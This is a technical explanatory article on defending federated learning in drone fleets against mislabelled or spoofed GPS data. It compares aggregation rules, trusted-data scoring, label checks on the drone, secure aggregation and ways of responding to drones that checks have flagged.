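| Averaging | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Lower bound for any method that cannot know who is honest | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |

When one drone in ten has mislabelled data, averaging, the trimmed mean and FABA differ little. FABA's guarantee becomes almost useless at three in ten, because that is close to one third, where its formula stops working.

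The constants are large enough to change these comparisons. With the constants from the proofs and one mislabelled participant in ten, FABA's guaranteed upper limit on the error is about 8 times that of averaging instead of twice, and the trimmed mean's can be 127 times that of averaging. A rule may still perform far better than its limit on real data. The theorem shows that no method can beat averaging by more than a constant factor in the worst case, but not that robust rules do worse in a particular fleet.

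The lower bound comes from two situations that the server cannot distinguish. Suppose the model has a single offset for the whole district, and nine drones have labels that fit an offset of 0 while the tenth has labels that fit 40 metres. If the tenth drone is mislabelled, the best offset for the honest drones is 0. If the tenth is the honest valley drone and one of the other nine has false labels that happen to fit 0, the best compromise for the honest drones is 40/9, or 4.4 metres. Any offset the server chooses is therefore wrong by at least 2.2 metres in one of the two situations. Averaging all ten drones gives 4 metres, which is wrong by 4 metres in the first situation and by less in the second, so its worst error is less than twice the minimum.

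The guarantee does not cover a street that only a mislabelled drone has photographed, because the honest loss $f$ includes only the honest participants' own data. The model could satisfy the theorem and still be 40 metres wrong on that street.

### Ten workers, one with false labels

Peng and colleagues tested their theory with ten simulated workers, one of which had mislabelled data. In the main mislabelling scheme, each class number $b$ was changed to $9-b$, so a handwritten 1 was labelled as an 8. The researchers divided the data among the workers at random, unevenly, or by giving each worker only one class.

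In softmax regression on handwritten digits, averaging was clearly the least accurate method when all workers had similar data. FABA and LFighter were the most accurate when the data was mildly uneven. When each worker held only one digit, averaging was the most accurate, although every method was much less accurate than training without false labels. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because no worker had correct labels for the mislabelled worker's digit.

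The pattern was similar for a small network trained on digits and a larger one trained on photographs. When each worker had data from only one class, averaging was again the most accurate method and the trimmed mean failed. When the researchers increased the number of workers with mislabelled data to two or three, all methods lost accuracy, but averaging generally remained the most accurate in this setting.

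A more detailed test with the digit network varied how uneven the data was and the share of the tenth worker's labels that were false. The table shows accuracy in per cent for part of that test.

| Data across workers | Tenth worker's labels | Averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Correct | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Similar | All false | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
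| Uneven | Correct | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Uneven | All false | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Very uneven | Correct | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Very uneven | All false | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| Extremely uneven | Correct | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Extremely uneven | All false | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The rows with correct labels measure the valley problem directly, because none of the data were poisoned. When the data were extremely uneven, the trimmed mean was still more than 14 percentage points less accurate than averaging, and FABA and LFighter were nearly 8 points less accurate. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so these losses are about as large as those from misclassifying most images of one digit or more. The rules probably caused them by discarding honest workers whose digits few others had.

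*On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, 2025) derives lower bounds on the convergence rate of gradient descent with robust rules. The bounds show a related trade-off between resisting bad participants and performing well when there are none.

Averaging did worse with false labels than the title of Peng and colleagues' paper suggests. It was the most accurate method in 21 of the 36 combinations they tried, but in only one of the six where all of the tenth worker's labels were false. When the data was also uneven, it was 11 points behind FABA and LFighter. The honest workers probably still had some correctly labelled examples of the affected digit, which became useful once the server dropped the mislabelled worker.

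If a drone uses the wrong map datum, all its labels are false, so its data resembles the cases in which averaging usually did worse than other rules. If its receiver was spoofed for part of one flight, its data resembles the partly mislabelled cases, in which averaging did better. For example, with very uneven data and 80 per cent of the tenth worker's labels false, averaging reached 91.6 per cent and the next best rule reached 86.8 per cent.

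In a fleet without a ground station, drones may have to exchange models only with their neighbours. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. A drone with two neighbours combines three models, including its own. If one neighbour has mislabelled data, a third of those models are bad, even if only a tenth of the fleet has mislabelled data. The guarantees for robust rules depend on this local share and on which participants are connected to each other, whereas the guarantee for a suitably weighted mean depends on the share in the whole network.

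In a test with ten participants, each holding one class of digits, the weighted mean performed well on two network layouts. Five robust rules performed worse than the weighted mean on one of them, a fan-shaped network. Peng and colleagues also found that LFighter performed poorly when the data were very uneven and removing the mislabelled participants would have split the network.

### The case for robust rules

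In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a broad class of loss functions, defences against participants that can send anything are not excessive even when the only threat is bad data. This seems to contradict the case for averaging.

Their argument compares two limits. The first is the smallest error that any method can guarantee when some participants train correctly on poisoned data. Its order is

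$$\delta \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ limits the average squared difference between the honest participants' gradients and their mean, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The second limit is the error of a particular robust method, in which participants send running averages of their gradients and the server takes a trimmed mean. Its order is the same even if the bad participants can send arbitrary updates. Protection against the stronger threat therefore costs nothing in the order of the final error, provided that fewer than half of the participants are bad by a fixed margin.

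The two papers differ in how much harm they assume bad data can do. Farhadkhani and colleagues let a poisoned participant's data be arbitrary, so its gradient can be arbitrarily large and averaging has no guarantee. Peng and colleagues limit that gradient to $A$. Their results suggest using averaging when false labels disturb training no more than differences between honest participants do, and robust rules when the disturbance can be much larger.

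One formula has a factor of $\delta$ and the other $\delta^2$ partly because they measure differences among honest participants in different ways. Farhadkhani and colleagues use the average difference, and Peng and colleagues use the largest. If one honest drone in ten differs from the rest by $\xi$, the average squared difference is about $\xi^2/10$. Multiplying by $\delta = 0.1$ gives $\xi^2/100$, which is also $\delta^2\xi^2$. The proofs of both lower bounds use two situations that the server cannot tell apart.

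Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared false data concentrated on a few participants with false data spread over all of them. If every participant has $b$ bad examples out of $m$, in addition to the fully poisoned participants, the error has the order

$$\delta\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu} + \frac{b}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variation within one participant's data. Suppose a tenth of the fleet's labels are false, honest drones differ from one another by 40 metres, and the labels on each drone scatter by 5 metres. Concentrating the false labels on one drone gives a term 64 times as large as spreading them evenly, since $40^2/5^2 = 64$. The Raspberry Pi experiment pointed the same way.

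### From map cells to coordinates

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on $A$ only for softmax classifiers with non-negative inputs, such as pixel brightness. A drone model that chooses among map cells is close to this case, but one that outputs coordinates is not.

With squared error and a single offset, $A$ equals the false offset, so it has no fixed limit. If one drone in ten had a receiver that reported positions 40 kilometres from the true ones, averaging could leave an error of 4 kilometres. The valley drone's honest data would still disagree by only about 40 metres, so $A$ and $\xi$ would no longer be comparable in size.

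As a rough estimate from the orders in the table, the trimmed mean has a better guarantee than averaging when $A$ exceeds $\xi/(1-2\delta)$. With one mislabelled drone in ten and honest differences of 40 metres, this value is 50 metres. The omitted constants could change it several-fold, so an operator could not use it as a threshold.

Regression also undermines the assumption about honest participants. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two honest participants and one parameter, $\theta$. The first participant's gradient is $\theta$, and the second's is always 0 because its only example does not depend on $\theta$. The difference grows without limit as $\theta$ grows, so no fixed $\xi$ can bound it. A drone with no images of the valley is in the same position as the second participant.

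Allouah and colleagues therefore let the permitted difference grow with the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H}\lVert \nabla f_k(w) - \nabla f(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert^2$$

$H$ is the set of honest participants, and $G$ and $B$ are constants. Under this condition, provably no method can guarantee a bounded error unless the share of bad participants is below $1/(2+B^2)$. This threshold is one half when $B = 0$ and falls as $B$ grows, which happens as honest participants become less alike.

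When the formula is applied to the valley's offset alone, $B^2$ is 8 if only one of nine honest drones has images of the valley. The share of bad drones must then be below one tenth, so one bad drone in a fleet of ten is too many. If two of the nine have images of the valley, $B^2$ falls to 3.5 and the limit rises to 18 per cent. Sending a second drone with an independent, reliable receiver over the valley can therefore do more than changing the aggregation rule.

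### Keeping the valley's correction

The operator can restore a limit on $A$ by restricting the labels. If the 100 map cells form a square one kilometre across, rejecting any position outside it keeps each false coordinate within 1,000 metres of the true one. One mislabelled drone in ten could still shift an average by up to 100 metres along each axis, so the limit is of little practical use. Training the model to choose a map cell instead means that its training no longer depends on the size of the false offset, but its answer is less precise.

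A clipped loss, such as Huber loss, limits the effect of each label without discarding it. This limits $A$ as long as the model's sensitivity to its parameters is also limited. However, clipping slows honest corrections too. If the loss switches from squared to linear at 10 metres, averaging needs 60 rounds to reduce the valley's error from 40 to 10 metres, compared with about 27 under squared error.

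Mixing makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of that update and those closest to it. Allouah and colleagues combined this method with the trimmed mean in a regression task with seven honest participants, each holding a single example, and three that sent manipulated updates. Training succeeded even though the honest participants differed extremely from one another.

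Mixing would not preserve a correction sent by only one valley drone. Suppose the server allows for one bad drone in ten and averages each update with its eight nearest neighbours. If one drone sends 20 metres and the other nine send 0, the 20 becomes 2.2, the zeros stay at 0, and the median is still 0. If two drones have correct images of the valley and both send 20 metres, the other eight updates become 2.2 metres and the median rises to 2.2. Some of the correction now reaches the shared model, but two spoofed drones sending the same false offset would shift the model just as much.

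If the server groups drones by area, it combines only the updates from drones that have flown in the valley and leaves out the updates of 0 from the rest. This requires a separate model, or a separate part of the model, for each area. If three drones have flown in the valley and one has false labels, the other two could outvote it. If only one drone has flown there, the median is that drone's update, so the server accepts the whole correction of 20 metres, whether or not it is correct. The server should assign drones to groups by flight plan, because a spoofed drone's recorded positions could place it in the wrong area.

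## Checking against trusted data and the drone's other sensors

When only one drone has photographed the valley, the server needs evidence from outside the updates to judge that drone's correction. This evidence can come from positions the operator has verified or from the drone's other instruments.

### Scoring updates against trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small set of examples with verified labels. In each round, the server trains its own copy of the shared model on this trusted data, just as the participants train theirs. The result is a reference update, $\Delta_0$. Participant $k$ then gets the trust score

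$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two updates, so a participant whose update points away from the reference scores zero. The server next rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$, which prevents a participant from dominating through sheer size, and averages the results with the scores as weights:

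$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k}\sum_k s_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

Cao and colleagues also multiply the combined update by a learning rate. They use the reference update to guide the average but do not include it. With 100 trusted images of handwritten digits, the model had an error rate of 5 per cent. Including the reference update in the average raised this to 7 per cent, and training on the trusted images alone gave 21 per cent.

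In the ten-drone example, suppose false labels have pushed the shared offset to 4 metres. The server's trusted images have correct positions, so its reference update is −2 metres. The nine honest drones also send −2 and score 1. The tenth sends +18 and scores 0. The offset falls to 2 metres and keeps halving. The same happens if five drones share the false offset, a case in which the median and Krum failed. On digits, FLTrust withstood the attacks that Cao and colleagues tried with up to 90 per cent of participants malicious.

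Scores from real updates separate honest and mislabelled participants less clearly. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment, with three of the ten participants training on mislabelled data, honest participants averaged 0.41. The mislabelled ones still averaged 0.23, because their labels were false only for circles and most of their training agreed with the server's. An operator would need to compare scores over many rounds to find the faulty drone.

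### What the trusted data must cover

Cao and colleagues expect the operator to collect the trusted data by hand, and give the example of Google employees typing on the company's phone keyboard. For a drone fleet, a survey crew could measure the positions of road markings or roof corners and link them to images. The operator could also make reference flights away from known interference, using a receiver checked against surveyed points. The reference equipment should not share settings with the fleet, because if both use the wrong map datum, FLTrust will give more weight to the updates that contain the error.

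With trusted images of the valley, the server could tell correct labels from false ones in the case where both produced identical updates. If the shared model is 40 metres wrong there, the reference update is +20 metres, and the server accepts the valley drone's +20-metre update in full. If the model is right, the reference update is zero and the server leaves the model unchanged.

Without such images, FLTrust slows a needed correction as much as a false one. Suppose the trusted data cover only the city centre, where the model's estimates need to move 5 metres east. Nine drones have no images of the valley, and their updates make only this change. The valley drone's update makes the same change in the centre but also moves the estimates for the valley by 20 metres. Written as (centre, valley), its update is (5, 20) and the reference is (5, 0), so its score is $5/\sqrt{5^2+20^2} = 0.24$. After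 rescaling and averaging, the valley estimates move by 0.13 metres, compared with 2 metres under plain averaging. An update of (5, −20) would get the same score and move them just as far the other way.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of poor coverage by drawing more and more of their 100 trusted images from a single class. In the runs with false labels, 20 of the 100 participants reversed their class numbers. The table shows the error rate on test images.

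| Share of trusted images from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, correct labels | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs, false labels | 18% | 20% | 24% | 90% | 90% |
| Clothing, correct labels | 11% | 12% | 15% | 16% | 90% |
| Clothing, false labels | 11% | 12% | 12% | 14% | 90% |

With ten classes, an error rate of 90 per cent is no better than guessing. Plain averaging had an error rate of 21 per cent on photographs with the same false labels, so badly chosen trusted data can do far more harm than the mislabelling. Moderate imbalance did little damage. But the evenly spread set had ten images per class, and a fleet whose map has 100 cells would need 1,000 trusted images to match that.

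Cao and colleagues also proved that FLTrust's error stays bounded for any number of malicious participants. The proof assumes that the trusted data and every participant's data come from the same distribution. Drones that each survey a different area don't meet this assumption.

### Testing the models that drones submit

The server can also run each submitted model on trusted examples and examine its answers. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* does this for models that detect GPS spoofing. It addresses a weakness in systems such as AntiFLipper, which give more weight to drones that report high accuracy. Each drone measures its accuracy on its own private data, so a compromised drone can exaggerate the figure and the server cannot verify it.

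The experiment split recorded signals among ten simulated drones, two of which were compromised. Those two trained the detector to accept certain fake signals, enlarged their updates and claimed 99 per cent accuracy.

The server held 6,000 trusted observations and used eight signal measurements that help to separate genuine signals from counterfeit ones. For each measurement, it took the counterfeit observations and replaced that one value with a value typical of genuine signals. It then checked how many of these altered observations each submitted model still recognised as counterfeit. A drone's suspicion score is its largest shortfall:

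$$s_i = \max_f\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{m_f - d_{i,f}}{\text{MAD}_f + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here $d_{i,f}$ is the share that drone $i$'s model recognised in test $f$, $m_f$ is the median over all drones, $\text{MAD}_f$ is the median distance from that median, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A score $s_i$ of up to 2 carries no penalty. Above that, the drone's weight is multiplied by $e^{-(s_i - 2)}$. For example, if the median is 60 per cent and the median distance from it is 2 points, a drone whose model recognises 50 per cent scores 5 and keeps about a twentieth of its weight. The server smooths the weights over several rounds, multiplies each drone's update by its weight and takes the median for each parameter.

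The next table shows how many more of the targeted counterfeit signals the detector accepted as genuine than after honest training.

| Rule | Change in signals wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Averaging weighted by reported accuracy | +30.4 points |
| Plain averaging | +24.2 points |
| FLTrust | +7.9 points |
| Median | +6.5 points |
| Multi-Krum, set to allow for two bad drones | +0.6 points |
| Behavioural probing with median | −2.7 points |

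The method flagged the compromised drones in all 72 cases (two drones, 12 rounds, three runs) and an honest drone in one of 288. Multi-Krum came close with much less computation, but its figure rose to 28.4 points when four drones were compromised and it was still set to allow for two. Probing's figure stayed between −2.7 and +1.1 points. The experiment had no run in which the compromised drones reported their accuracy truthfully, so it does not isolate the harm done by the exaggeration.

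The detection failed when honest drones had different data. When the share of counterfeit signals ranged from 19 to 59 per cent across drones, the method flagged the compromised ones in only 8 per cent of cases, and with a wider range it flagged none. A model's score falls as the typical distance from the median grows. If that distance grows from 2 points to 10, the model in the example above scores 1 instead of 5 and escapes any penalty. In these cases, the median provided most of the protection.

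All the data came from one receiver, and even when nobody tampered with its training, the detector recognised only 53 per cent of counterfeit signals. The researchers tested only one kind of attack designed to evade the probes, and it failed.

For a position model, the server could measure each submitted model's error in metres at the surveyed points. With the shared offset at 4 metres, the tenth drone's model would be 22 metres off, and the honest drones' models would each be 2 metres off. Unlike FLTrust's scores, this test shows the size of the error.

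### Checking labels on the drone

A drone can check its position labels before training, while it still has the timestamps and the readings from its other sensors. The simplest check, like EASA's for airliners, is a speed limit on successive labels:

$$\frac{\lVert y_{i+1} - y_i\rVert}{t_{i+1} - t_i} \le v_{\max}$$

Suppose a drone has a top speed of 20 metres per second and takes a picture every two seconds. It is flying north at 15 metres per second when a spoofing transmitter shifts its reported position 400 metres east. Between two pictures, the drone appears to have moved 401 metres, a speed of about 200 metres per second. This is above its top speed, so the data correctly fails the check.

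However, the next pair of labels passes, because both contain the same 400-metre offset. If the spoofing lasts 20 minutes, it affects about 600 images but produces only two impossible jumps, one when it starts and one when the receiver recovers. The software therefore has to set aside every image between the jumps, or every image after the first jump if the receiver does not recover before landing.

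A drift of 2 metres a minute adds up to 40 metres over a 20-minute flight, but it passes the speed check because it changes the drone's apparent speed by at most 0.03 metres per second. Comparing the labels with the movement that the drone's camera and motion sensors measured may not expose the drift either. If that measurement can be wrong by 1 per cent of the distance flown, it could be out by 180 metres after 18 kilometres, which is too large an error to reveal a 40-metre offset. The same is true over ten seconds, when the measurement could be out by 1.5 metres and the drift is only 0.3 metres.

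Hovering makes the drift easier to detect because the camera keeps the same ground in view and its measurement error hardly grows. After five minutes, the positions from the labels and the camera would differ by 10 metres. If the autopilot uses the spoofed receiver to hold its position, the drone itself slowly moves, and the labels stay constant while the camera records the ground moving.

On sloping ground, height can reveal a horizontal error in a labelled position. A barometer and a downward rangefinder together give the height of the ground below the drone, which the software can compare with a terrain map at the labelled position. On a valley side that rises 30 metres for every 100 metres of horizontal distance, a 40-metre error up or down the slope changes the expected ground height by 12 metres. The same error on flat ground doesn't change the expected height, so this check would miss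 it.

Comparing labels with the flight plan is less useful, because an autopilot that steers by a spoofed receiver keeps the reported positions on the planned route while the drone itself flies to one side of it. Checking labels against a map boundary catches only those that fall outside the district.

The strongest check is a second positioning source whose errors are independent of the receiver's, which rules out the fleet's own model. Measuring the radio distance to one ground station is not enough because it can miss an offset to one side. At a range of 1 kilometre, an offset of 40 metres directly away from the station changes the distance by 40 metres, but the same offset to one side changes it by only 0.8 metres. Matching the images to a satellite map can reveal an offset in any direction. If the match can detect differences above 15 metres, it catches the drift after seven and a half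 minutes. Labels recorded before then are already up to 15 metres wrong, so the drone should also recheck the earlier images.

These checks suit labelling errors caused by spoofed receivers and faulty equipment. A participant that falsifies its labels can switch the checks off or edit the sensor records to match. An operator that controls the software on every drone can make this difficult, but a fleet shared by several organisations may have no such operator.

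### Correcting labels with the shared model

The shared model can also help to find wrong labels. Fed-RoSeC, the malware-detection system of Augello and colleagues, begins with several ordinary training rounds. The server then compares the participants' models, sorts similar participants into groups and isolates the suspicious ones. It retrains the shared model on the remaining participants and sends it to the isolated ones, which correct their own labels:

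1. The participant calculates the model's loss on each of its examples.
2. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for examples that the model finds easy and one for examples that it finds hard.
3. It replaces the labels with the highest losses by the model's answers, using a threshold meant to limit mistaken changes to 5 per cent.
4. It estimates how many wrong labels remain and rejoins training if the number is low enough.

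The participant and server repeat this until the labels stop changing. Any participants still in the suspicious group then replace all their labels with the model's answers, and everyone trains together.

Augello and colleagues tested the system with 100 participants and about 78,000 Android programs. It reduced the share of wrong labels to below 10 per cent in all three cases they examined in detail, including one that started at 76 per cent. FedCorr, an earlier correction method, made the labels worse when more than half were wrong at the start, because its model had been trained on mostly wrong labels.

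Position labels would be harder to correct. The malware labels have only two values, so the opposite of a wrong label is always right, whereas a drone's wrong label would be replaced with the model's own position estimate, along with any error in it. A steady offset also gives all of a drone's images a similar loss. If all the tenth drone's labels are 40 metres off, the two bell curves may separate clear images from blurred ones instead of correct labels from false ones. Only the final step, which replaces all the labels, would deal with such a drone.

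Relabelling works worst in the places where the fleet most needs the data. Once the server has isolated the valley drone, the remaining drones have no images of the valley to retrain the model on. The retrained model's position estimates there may be far off, and the valley drone would replace correct positions with them.

Each participant estimates its own remaining error, so a dishonest one could ignore the corrections, claim that its labels are now clean, and rejoin training. The server would have to examine that participant's later updates to detect the false claim.

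### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation prevents the server from examining those updates. In a common design, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three drones have updates of 1, −1 and 20. The first pair shares the number 7, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share −5. The drones send

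$$1 + 7 + 12 = 20, \qquad -1 - 7 - 5 = -13, \qquad 20 - 12 + 5 = 13$$

The sum is still 20, but the individual numbers no longer show which drone had the large update. Real systems draw the random numbers from a much wider range and can recover if a drone loses its connection.

Combining participants' updates does improve privacy. Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered every label in a participant's batch of five sketches from one update computed in a single training step. When they had only the combined update of five or ten participants, their estimate of how often each label occurred was worse than an uninformed guess. If a drone's labels are map cells, the same technique applied to its individual update could reveal where it has flown.

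*RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) combines secure aggregation with a defence against poisoning. It splits each update into coded shares so that the server can still compute the update's cosine similarity to a reference update, much as FLTrust does. Mai, Yan and Pang report that it reduces communication and computing overhead by more than 75 per cent compared with BREA, an earlier system of this type.

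*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) explains why such systems require so much computation. Even comparing two hidden numbers takes a lot of work, because the time it takes must not reveal anything about them. Medians and sorting require many comparisons. The paper also lists several other approaches. Like BREA, ByzSecAgg adapts Multi-Krum to hidden updates. ShieldFL computes similarities on encrypted data, and SEAR relies on protected hardware.

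In their own system, which solves a different problem, the server sees every update and publishes a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed rule for excluding outliers, without revealing the updates to anyone else. The proof could help organisations that share a fleet but do not fully trust whoever runs the ground station. The average loss of accuracy under attack was below 4 per cent, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale they tested.

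Participants can also prove that an update stays below a certain size or that they carried out a training step correctly, as *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes. Neither proof would expose a drone with mislabelled data, because the drone trains correctly on wrong positions and may send an update of normal size.

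If one company owns all ten drones and the ground station, it may not need secure aggregation. If the company does use it, the server can still test the combined model at surveyed points. This test reveals an error in the model but not which drone caused it.

### Responding to a flag

Pravija Raj P V and colleagues include both resistance to an attack and automatic recovery from it in robustness. Once a check has flagged a drone, the operator can limit its future influence on the model, correct its data or undo what the model has already learned from it.

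Reducing the drone's weight is easy to reverse. If the server cuts the tenth drone's weight to a quarter of an honest drone's, its share of the average falls from 10 to 2.7 per cent, and the limit of the shared offset falls from 4 metres to 1.1. In an area that only this drone has photographed, the cut only slows the growth of the error, which is 5.1 metres after ten rounds instead of 16.1 but still tends to 40.

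Excluding a drone prevents it from adding new errors but also discards its correctly labelled images. In *Towards Reliable Participation in UAV-Enabled Federated Edge Learning on Non-IID Data*, Cheriguene, Jaafar and colleagues (2023) warn that treating small clusters of updates as malicious inevitably removes relevant data from honest participants, because clustering is inaccurate. Their own scheme for drone fleets also uses clustering to remove malicious drones, but with a different method.

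If the labels are off by a known, constant amount, for example because of a wrong map datum, the operator can subtract that offset and keep all the images. A spoofed flight is harder to repair. The operator can either recompute its positions from a satellite map or delete its images.

Unlike these steps, restoring an earlier copy of the shared model removes what it has already learned from mislabelled data, even in areas that no other drone has photographed. If a spoofed flight entered training in round 31, the operator can go back to the model from round 30. This requires saved models and a record of which flights each drone used in each round. It also discards what all the drones have learned since, and if the drift was slow, the operator may not know how far back to go.

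Subtracting a drone's past updates takes less work than retraining but can leave a large error. In the first four rounds of the 40-metre example, the tenth drone's updates contributed 7.6 metres to the average, but the shared offset is only 3.75 metres because the other drones' updates counteracted part of this. Subtracting the tenth drone's contribution therefore leaves an offset of −3.8 metres, which is about as large an error in the opposite direction. Removing the drone's influence properly requires the other drones to repeat their training from the restored model. Until new data arrive, the navigation software should not rely on that model in areas that only the excluded drone had photographed.

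The right response to a flag also depends on how often flags are false. In the probing experiment with moderately uneven data, lowering the suspicion threshold from 2 to 0.5 raised the detection rate to 38.9 per cent but flagged honest drones 11.8 per cent of the time. At those rates, a fleet of nine honest drones and one bad one would average about 1.1 false flags and 0.4 correct ones per round, so nearly three in four flags would be false.

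A false alarm delays the correction by a few rounds if the operator holds back the valley drone's update while somebody inspects its receiver. But if the server excludes the drone permanently, the model's positions in the valley stay 40 metres wrong.
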